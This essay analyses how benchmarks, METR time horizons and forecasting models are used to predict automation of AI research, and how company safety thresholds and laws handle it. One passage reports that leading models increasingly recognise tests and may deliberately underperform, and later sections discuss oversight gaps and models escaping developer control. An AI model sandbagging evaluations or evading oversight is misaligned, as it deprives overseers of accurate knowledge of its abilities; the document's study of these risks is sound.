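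On KernelBench's Level 2, scores rose from 36% for DeepSeek-R1's single attempts to 100% for the system built on GPT-5.1. Another gain of the same size would put the score at 164%, which is impossible, so the trend has to flatten near 100%. Forecasters can't tell from the early scores where the flattening will start.

Equal increases in a benchmark score also may not represent equal improvements. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts benchmark scores with temperature, where each additional degree Celsius is the same amount hotter. A higher score usually means a better model, but it doesn't show how much better. The paper gives the example of a test of making scientific breakthroughs, where any success would be transformative and a higher success rate would add comparatively little. But for an agent that monitors a training run overnight unsupervised, an increase in success rate from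 98% to 99.9% may matter most.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR gets around the ceiling by asking how long a task a model can complete, with length measured in skilled-human time. It pays people to do each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model about six times on each task and fits a curve to the passes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

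$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), so an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, *t* = 2^(α/β).

Suppose a model passes half of the four-hour tasks, and its odds of passing a task halve each time the task length doubles. Two later models each double the horizon, which is the task length at which a model passes half of the tasks.

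| 50% time horizon | 1-hour tasks | 4-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 89% | 67% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 94% | 80% | 50% |

A benchmark of one-hour tasks would show progress slowing, since the gains shrink from 9 points to 5, while one of 16-hour tasks would show it speeding up. But the horizon doubles both times. In the table, the first model's 80% horizon is one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

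A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, and agents usually finish much sooner than people do. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would have helped only with the last group. The people METR times are new to the task, so a two-hour task is what a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

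### From one hour to 27

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. METR's data at the time showed that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

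The revised suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. These long tasks separate the strongest models, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and used estimates for the other 26. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a mid-January forecast that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks of that forecast, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally but decided that the forecast had been much too conservative. By May, METR was warning that its suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

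METR's November update added much longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and Faisal reports that these horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours now looks good, though it was for a different task suite. Going from one hour to 27 in about 20 months is nearly five doublings, or one every 4.2 months, which is also much faster than the original trend of one every seven months.

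In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong author, reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in the human task times. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is reassuring for forecasts, because a factor of 2.3 corresponds to only about four months of progress at the current pace. If METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, the doubling time itself could be wrong, but this possibility remains untested.

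Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem by dropping the assumption in METR's formula that every doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When they refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

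Outside that range, METR's assumption held up well, but nobody knows whether it will hold for tasks that take weeks. If a 200-hour task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 30-hour one, a small improvement in the model could greatly lengthen the horizon. If the difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could stop growing even while models improve.

### How AI 2027 got from RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

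*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by a group now called the AI Futures Project, in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. One of its forecasting methods started from RE-Bench, the seven research-engineering problems on which METR had compared agents with experts. The goal was a date for a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the coding work of a company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. The method had four steps:

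1. Fit a curve to the best RE-Bench scores and estimate when agents would saturate the benchmark.
2. List what an agent that had done so might still lack. The forecasters named longer tasks, large codebases, work without ready-made feedback, several projects at once, specialised knowledge of a company's code, and low cost and high speed. They added an allowance for anything they had missed.
3. Estimate how many months each gap would take to close, as a range.
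4. Draw a value from each range, add them all to the saturation date, and repeat many times to get a spread of dates. The forecasters also allowed for AI speeding up its own development along the way.

The forecasters used RE-Bench data to estimate the saturation date. They could use METR's time horizons to estimate the gap for longer tasks, but they still had to guess how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. They relied mostly on judgment for the other gaps, because no benchmark tracked how quickly agents were learning to coordinate projects or manage without feedback.

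Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a forecast has RE-Bench saturating in mid-2026 and adds 36 months for the gaps, which gives mid-2029. The forecast moves by six months if saturation comes six months late, but by three years if the gaps take twice as long as the forecasters guessed. The benchmark settles the part of the forecast that was least in doubt. METR's suite, which includes RE-Bench, was nearly saturated by early 2026, but that is almost no evidence about the gaps.

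The group later built a model around METR's time horizons. According to Transformer, it called them "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The new milestone was an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters still had to choose which time horizon corresponds to that milestone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one year because Opus 4.6 was so impressive.

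The table gives the number of months from November 2026 until the horizon would reach various targets, assuming the 50% horizon is now 27 hours, the 80% horizon is a quarter of that, and a person works 2,000 hours a year.

| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One work-year at 50% success | 22 | 43 |
| One work-year at 80% success | 30 | 57 |
| Three work-years at 80% success | 35 | 69 |

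The dates all use the same starting point but range from autumn 2028 to summer 2032. The seven-month trend is older and fits the recent data badly, but even with the 3.6-month trend, the choice of target changes the date by more than a year.

Lifland and Kokotajlo came to see this as a huge weakness. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it isn't clear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Forecasters also disagree about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially. The three authors now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They subtract 1 from the uplift, because an uplift of 1 means no help, and estimate how often the remainder doubles. An uplift of 1.5 would then grow to 2, 3 and 5. Uplift is closer to what they want to predict, but the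 method depends on knowing the uplift, and developers in METR's trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

### What the AI 2027 group forecasts now

The group's comparisons of its scenario with events have varied widely. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

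They read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. In their most aggressive model three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By their definition, this will exist when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

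| What they extrapolate | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| The recent rate of improvement in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its R&D tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extra research speedup per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
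| Employees' reports of their own speedup | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly closely, but they aren't independent. Most rely on METR's report or on figures from Anthropic, so if Anthropic's benchmark progress overstates its research progress, several of the forecasts will be too early. Lifland and colleagues' full model also gives later dates when they add an estimate that AI was speeding up progress only 1.2-fold in May. They published quickly, warned of possible errors, and couldn't determine why their earlier model had been so far off. I would give some weight to the change of direction but very little to the exact months forecast.

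### Do the horizons hold for real work?

METR's horizons come from tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam tested whether they carry over to the work inside AI companies. The method has three steps:

1. Take a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and convert it into a METR-style time horizon.
2. Use OpenAI's and Google's data on real tasks to estimate the task length at which their AI succeeds 80% of the time.
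3. Divide the first figure by the second.

For matching models, the benchmark horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. When Naam used the best models at the start of September instead, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

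The choice of 80% has a large effect on these results. OpenAI's success rates on two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks can be used to compare 80% with 50%. Fitting METR's formula to the middle of each range gives the following rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures lie far outside the data, but the October figure is close to Naam's. At 50% success, the gap with METR's 27 hours is about twelvefold instead of over a hundredfold, and the horizon doubles every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 50% figure is more useful for judging how quickly the agents are improving, while the 80% figure matters to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

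Naam's addendum takes up three objections. One is that some real tasks may be impossible, for instance because the agent lacks permission to open a file. Such tasks could greatly reduce the 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible for this reason or others like it, the 50% horizon of the four-hour model falls only from four hours to 2.8, but its 80% horizon falls from an hour to 15 minutes. If 20% are impossible, the model has no 80% horizon, however capable it is. An employer still loses time when an impossible task fails, so the low figure can be a fair measure of the model's usefulness even when it is a poor measure of its ability.

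Another objection is that the capabilities index may not be the ideal measure. Converting an index score into hours adds a source of error. The 26.7 hours also looks too high if it is an 80% horizon like the rest of the comparison, since METR's own measurements reach 27 hours only at 50%. A quarter of 27 hours is about 7 hours, or around 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so this objection weakens Naam's ratio of 33 much less than the ratio of 133.

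Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies Naam studied. Naam argues that Anthropic has not released data good enough to check this, and that withholding it is irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. Anthropic would need a lead of 18 months to explain the whole gap, because a factor of 33 is five doublings at METR's current rate, but the public models of Anthropic and OpenAI score close together on benchmarks.

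Forecasts depend most on whether the gap between horizons on benchmarks and on real work is stable. If horizons on real work are 12 times shorter but double just as fast, they reach any given length about 13 months after benchmark horizons do. If they double more slowly, the delay keeps growing. OpenAI's data can't show which is happening, because the company's researchers changed what they delegated over the same months.

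### From doubled progress to a tenfold speedup

Naam argues that forecasts go further than the evidence from real work supports. Cotra draws the opposite conclusion from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled, arguing that AI must be making the company's researchers much more than twice as fast. The calculation depends on five assumptions.

1. *Progress has doubled, and AI is the main cause.* METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

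2. *Growth in training compute has not sped up.* Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to more than double their pace to double the total. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total to four, with computing power still contributing one, requires three units from better methods. Cotra estimates a speedup of 2.5 to 3 times for methods, and widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

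3. *Labour and experiments matter equally.* Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, with equal weights:

$$\text{research progress} = \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

4. *AI has not increased the computing power available for experiments.* Labour then has to grow by the square of the speedup in methods, which gives 4 to 9 times.

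5. *Ideas get harder to find.* Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra arrives at roughly 10 times, and calls the figure very uncertain.

With a tenfold speedup in this sense, each researcher would work as if they had ten days for every day that passes. This differs from giving each researcher nine colleagues, who would get in each other's way.

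The estimated labour speedup is sensitive to the inputs. With the equal split in the example, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies a labour speedup of 2.6 to 25 times, before any allowance for harder ideas. The weight on labour matters just as much. If methods improve 2.5 times as fast, the implied increase in labour is under 4 times with a weight of 0.7, 6 times with equal weights, and 21 times with a weight of 0.3.

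The formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If researchers spend half their time waiting for results and can't shorten the wait, Amdahl's law limits them to twice their old speed, however much help they get with the rest of their work. Methods then couldn't advance three times as fast, and METR's finding would need another explanation, such as researchers choosing more informative experiments.

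Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report a speedup of about 12 times, close to the calculated figure. Their reports are weak support for that figure, given how wrong people have been about their own productivity. The reasoning is still useful because it distinguishes overall progress from researchers' productivity. A forecaster who assumes that productivity has only doubled when progress doubles will underestimate how much AI is contributing.

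### Earlier automation or a feedback loop?

A faster pace today doesn't show whether the pace will keep rising. Lifland and colleagues include a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in around a year, but only if there is a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips.

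That condition distinguishes two explanations for a speedup, both of which would look like a doubling over one year. AI may have taken over part of the research earlier than people expected, in which case progress speeds up but could then hold steady at the new pace. Or each improvement may make AI systems so much better at research that the next one arrives sooner, and progress keeps accelerating.

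The outcome depends on a race between better AI researchers and harder problems. Suppose AI does all the research and takes four months to double the efficiency of its software. The same chips can now do twice as much AI labour. By Cotra's formula, with no extra computing power for experiments, that makes research 1.41 times as fast. How long the next doubling takes depends on how much more research it needs:

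- If each doubling needs 1.2 times as much research as the last, the next one takes 3.4 months and the one after that 2.9. Five doublings take about 15 months.
- If each needs 1.7 times as much, the next takes 4.8 months and the one after that 5.8. Five doublings take about 30 months, and progress keeps slowing.

No benchmark measures how fast research problems get harder. The estimated speedup from AI rose from 1.2-fold in May to 1.7-fold in November, which could be a sign of a feedback loop. But companies also handed more work to AI over those months, which would raise the speedup even without one. Cotra's forecast of superintelligence within a year depends on the acceleration compounding.

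### Rankings, trend breaks and dates

Benchmarks are most dependable for ranking models. Lewis, who rejects nearly every claim about the size of an improvement, accepts that a higher score is evidence of a better model. But the top-ranked model may still be inadequate for a given job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index.

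An index like Epoch AI's has no ceiling, which makes it a better forecasting scale than any single percentage, but its units are still partly a matter of choice. If a company's models score 0, 1 and 3 in successive years, the yearly gain doubles. If we add 1 to each score and take the base-2 logarithm, the scores become 0, 1 and 2, and the yearly gain is constant. The models rank in the same order on both scales. A forecaster who extends the trend will predict accelerating progress on the first scale and steady progress on the second, and has to give a reason for preferring one.

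Sudden changes in a trend are harder to attribute to the choice of scale. Stretching a scale smoothly can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't create a sharp break, let alone breaks at the same date on several unrelated measures. The breaks that Epoch AI found on three metrics, mostly in programming and mathematics, are therefore good evidence that something changed, at least in work that a program can check.

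Benchmark scores are much less useful for predicting when AI research and development will be fully automated than for predicting scores in the near future. To date full automation, a forecaster has to decide what score would be enough, how well checkable work represents the rest of research, and whether faster progress will speed up later progress. None of this can be worked out from the scores. Cotra's January forecast looked less than a year ahead and used an existing measure, so anyone could check it. METR's figure of 27 hours fell well inside Cotra's middle range of 15 to 40.

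## Can a benchmark decide whether a safety threshold has been crossed?

AI companies' safety policies list capabilities that call for extra precautions, including the ability to automate AI research. A benchmark score can help show that a model lacks this ability, but it can't by itself show that the model has it, because no benchmark covers a researcher's whole job.

Evaluators therefore look for easier tasks that anyone who can do the job could do. A model that could replace a junior AI researcher should be able to do most tasks that a junior researcher finishes in a day. If it fails those tasks even after evaluators have tried hard to get its best performance, it very probably can't do the job. A model that passes may still be unable to choose a useful experiment or notice that a result is wrong.

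Made-up numbers illustrate how much an evaluator can learn either way. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model can do the whole job.

| Test | Pass rate of models that can do the job | Pass rate of models that can't | Chance it can, after a fail | Chance it can, after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test, strong elicitation | 95% | 20% | 0.7% | 35% |
| Hard test, weak elicitation | 50% | 10% | 6% | 36% |
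| Saturated test | 95% | 95% | 10% | 10% |

Failing a hard benchmark is nearly conclusive evidence that a model has not crossed the safety threshold, but passing does not establish that it has. A failure is much weaker evidence if evaluators did little to elicit the model's abilities, because a capable model could easily have failed too. Once nearly every model passes, evaluators learn nothing about the threshold from either result.

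The reasoning also assumes that the job requires the task. Many AI researchers rarely write kernels, so a model that was superb at everything else could fail a kernel test and still be a good researcher. This is a reason to use several different tasks. Another assumption is that the model is trying to pass. Chan and colleagues note that leading models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. If a model held back on purpose, failing the test would not show that it lacked the ability.

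### The cost of staying ahead

Evaluators can respond to saturation by writing harder tests, but these are expensive. Suppose an evaluator wants 50 new tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours, with two people attempting each one. That is 3,200 hours of expert work. At $300 an hour, it costs $960,000, not including the cost of designing the tasks or of failed attempts.

The time needed to build a benchmark is a bigger problem than the money. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best models will be able to complete tasks four times longer than they can manage now in about seven months. An evaluator who spends six of those months building a suite of such tasks can then use it for only about five weeks to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

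After failing to find the limits of Claude Mythos 5, METR wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks to set an upper limit by testing alone. It judged that the model probably couldn't automate long research projects, based partly on what it knew about earlier models and on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic. That judgment may well be sound, but METR didn't reach it from test results alone.

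### Anthropic's kernel test

Anthropic used kernel optimisation to rule out dangerous research ability, but the test stopped being useful within about a year. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary safety framework, records that the company added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In the same revision, it stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance, because these could miss new risks or be too cautious. It would instead make a positive case that each model was far enough from the threshold. In March 2025, it split the threshold into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research work and the other for dramatically speeding up AI progress.

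The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Part of the evidence for this came from automated research tasks. In the kernel task, the model had to speed up a GPU program. Anthropic counted a 4-fold speedup as one hour of expert work, a 200-fold speedup as eight hours and a 300-fold speedup as forty.

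At the top of that scale, a 200-fold speedup counts as a day's work and a 300-fold speedup as a week's, although the program runs only 1.5 times faster. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 252-fold in November 2025, between the two marks.

Three months later, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model, reported a best speedup of 427-fold. The model needed a new scaffold to reach that speedup, and achieved less than half as much in Anthropic's standard setup. The same model therefore fell well short of the forty-hour mark with the standard scaffold and far exceeded it with the new one. Testing only the standard setup would have given Anthropic false reassurance.

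Another of Anthropic's tests stopped being useful in the same way. Winsome Marketing reports that the company runs a fixed optimisation task at every release, on which a skilled researcher gets a speedup of about 4 in four to eight hours. Claude Opus 4 reached 3 in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52 by April 2026. The first score was some evidence that the model couldn't yet match a day of a researcher's work. The second is 13 times the human figure, but it doesn't show that the model can do 13 days of research, or even a single day of another kind of research.

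### What replaced the tests

By the time of Opus 4.6, most of Anthropic's automated research tests were saturated. The company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, and concluded from their answers that it could not. The answers about Mythos Preview were less clear. One of 18 people thought the model could already replace a junior researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on its scaffold. Anthropic expected these numbers to fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model.

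Such a discussion can clear up a misunderstanding about what "fully automate" means, but it can also push people towards the answer their employer needs. A kernel test has many faults, but a manager's follow-up questions don't change its score.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Claude model automating research in any field. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) said that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR's evaluators had seen non-public material as well as the published text. They objected to the report's argument, which does not mean that its conclusion was wrong.

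Anthropic's next risk report, in August, introduced a harder test called CoBench. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes it as a test in which the model has to find the root cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The company left out problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. It thought a score of about 85% would indicate that a model could fully substitute for its research staff.

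| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 (internal) | 62.8% |

CoBench is closer to a researcher's work than a kernel task is, because its problems come from Anthropic's own projects and weren't written as a test. But people had already noticed each problem and decided it was worth solving. The 85% bar is also a guess, since no one has measured the score of a model that can replace the staff. And because Anthropic filtered out the problems Mythos Preview did well on, that model's 54.8% understates how much of the original work it could do.

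Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to keep Model 2 for internal use. A safety policy that required tests only before a public release would not have covered it, even though a model used inside the company is the most likely to speed up its research.

### The threshold of doubled progress

The version of the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 has two ways to cross the threshold for automated AI research. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at up to five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three parts:

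1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI.
2. It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering is substantially responsible, and not just more staff or computing power.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

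The policy defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' progress in one. In its example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are worth a 9-fold increase in computing power. Doubled progress would therefore be worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year.

The doubling is still far from what Anthropic fears most. According to Mowshowitz, the August report describes the acute danger as an increase of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a year. At the 9-fold yearly rate in the policy's example, a thousandfold increase would normally take a little over three years, and a ten-billionfold increase would take more than ten years. Anthropic treats the doubling as a possible early warning of such an increase, so crossing the threshold doesn't mean that a catastrophe is near.

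The threshold depends on a measured rate of progress, but the decision still relies on benchmarks because the main public measure of that rate, Anthropic's capabilities index, is made of benchmark scores. If those benchmarks saturate or cover only checkable work, any judgment about whether the threshold has been crossed will have the same faults.

The rate of progress also takes a long time to measure. If a company needs six months of new models to be confident that its pace has doubled, it will by then have made a year's worth of progress at the old rate. A hard enough capability test on a single model can give a warning much sooner.

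Anthropic has found its threshold difficult to word, and revised it in April and again in July. In July it decided that a steady pace of progress would not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would be much slower without AI, because the steady trend might continue. Google DeepMind may be in this position, in which case it would be below Anthropic's threshold no matter how much of its research AI was doing.

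That rule is a defensible way to detect a runaway feedback loop, but a poor way to detect whether people still understand and control the research, because they can lose that understanding or control at any speed.

### METR's review of the August report

In August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

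METR read a private version of the report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR disagreed with the report about the early-warning threshold, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

The private version was less definite than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

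METR is right about the wording. Nobody can measure the speed of AI research to within 2%, so speedups of 1.97 and 2.03 are practically the same result, yet they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The published estimates from the autumn show how imprecise the measurement is. Mowshowitz lists a speedup of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in one for a Haiku model, and METR's estimate of 1.9, which includes unreleased models.

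Cotra concluded from METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's pace that the company had crossed the threshold. In a stock-market filing the same week, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. One reason for caution is that METR compared the recent pace with the average over an earlier period, while the policy compares it with the fastest sustained pace. If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace before AI helped much was 1.2 times that average, a recent pace of 1.9 times the average would be only about 1.6 times the fastest sustained pace.

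The date matters because Anthropic planned to have certain precautions ready by the time its models reached the threshold. It would finish ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and become better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try. If the models reached the threshold in July, all of these precautions were due then. In August, Mowshowitz judged that the company was not close to completing them.

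Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped that unconditional commitment, arguing that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. It still commits to delaying development as needed in some cases, such as when it has a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and no strong argument that it has contained the risk.

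Mowshowitz expects any leading company to rewrite a threshold that its model crosses without seeming dangerous. He also expects companies to take precautions when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. If he is right, a company's actions depend more on its managers' judgment at the time than on the written threshold. Outsiders can still use the threshold to see when that judgment has changed, as long as the company publishes each revision, as Anthropic does.

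### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The "Critical" level is fully automated AI research, which requires either a superhuman research agent or several months of progress at five times the 2024 rate. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also separates faster progress from full automation.

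| Company | Threshold for what AI can do | Threshold for the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Double the normal rate, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI | High: like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent | Critical: five times the 2024 rate for several months |
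| Google DeepMind | Replace any Google team working on improving AI, at about the same cost | AI has helped to speed up progress substantially beyond historical rates |

A company whose progress had doubled because of AI could be past Anthropic's threshold but far short of OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI's High threshold is lower than Anthropic's, because an assistant can be very useful to researchers without doubling the company's pace of progress. Under OpenAI's framework, a High model requires stronger security. If a model reached Critical, the company would halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards would be enough.

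All three companies use benchmarks mainly as alarms. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" on automated tests, and experts look more closely at any model that passes one. It has used MLE-bench and PaperBench this way in its system cards. Google DeepMind sets alert levels below its critical ones, and tested Gemini 2.5 with RE-Bench. This is a sensible use for a benchmark, since a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary investigation. But once every new model sets off the alarm, the decision depends entirely on the investigation.

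Each company's record of its own development is the best evidence about the pace of progress. Google DeepMind's steady capability index is evidence that the company hasn't crossed its acceleration threshold. The index is much weaker evidence about the automation threshold, because a system might be able to replace a research team before the company has used it to do so.

### What the law requires

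GovAI writes that company frameworks like these served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. None of the three laws sets a benchmark score or a rate of progress at which a developer must act on automated AI research.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain the thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses those thresholds. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if it could lead to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage through certain routes, such as help with making weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated AI research isn't one of these routes, though it could make several of these risks arrive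 sooner.

SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. The developer's framework must address the risk that such a model could get around human oversight, and the developer must regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of internal use. So a model like Anthropic's Model 2 isn't exempt just because the public can't use it.

Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress doesn't automatically become a legal duty under this law. The company calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it handles requirements such as SB 53's in separate compliance documents.

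New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It requires developers to publish frameworks and to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A gradual doubling in the pace of research isn't an incident, so a company could cross its own threshold without having to report anything under that rule.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most explicit of the three. A company can sign it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that signatories should consider when looking for large-scale risks. Signatories must also assess the risk of losing control of a model, define their own levels of risk, and estimate when they will reach the next level. The code also calls for strong elicitation in evaluations.

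### Indicators beyond benchmarks

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated research and what follows from it. Benchmark scores are the first, and they recommend combining them with records of what happens inside companies, such as these:

| Indicator | What would suggest automation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time, logged by software | Less time writing code, more time directing AI and reviewing its work | A change in the company's priorities |
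| How the company divides its computing power | A larger share goes to running AI models internally | Models that use more computing power for each task |
| Computing's share of research spending | The share rises as AI takes over work that salaries used to pay for | Larger training runs |
| What AI may do without human approval | The list grows to include important actions | A company that has become less careful |
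| AI's part in major decisions | Leaders adopt AI recommendations with few changes | Leaders who have become less critical |

Suppose a company spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on research staff, so computing is 80% of the total. If it spends $18 billion on computing the next year and still spends $2 billion on staff, computing's share rises to 90%. The increase could come from AI agents doing researchers' work or from one very large training run. The breakdown of computing power would help distinguish the two, because training runs and agents fall into different categories.

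The number of researchers would be a poor early warning of full automation, though it seems like the most natural thing to count. Chan and colleagues point out that people may become more valuable just before full automation, because each of them can direct more AI work. A company might therefore keep hiring until AI could do the last tasks that needed a person.

Several of the measures concern oversight, which the thresholds on pace don't cover. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. A company could estimate it by sampling AI-written code and analyses at random, recording how closely anyone reviewed each one, and counting the faults found later. If faults became more common while AI was also taking a larger part in major decisions, that would be a serious warning even if progress hadn't sped up.

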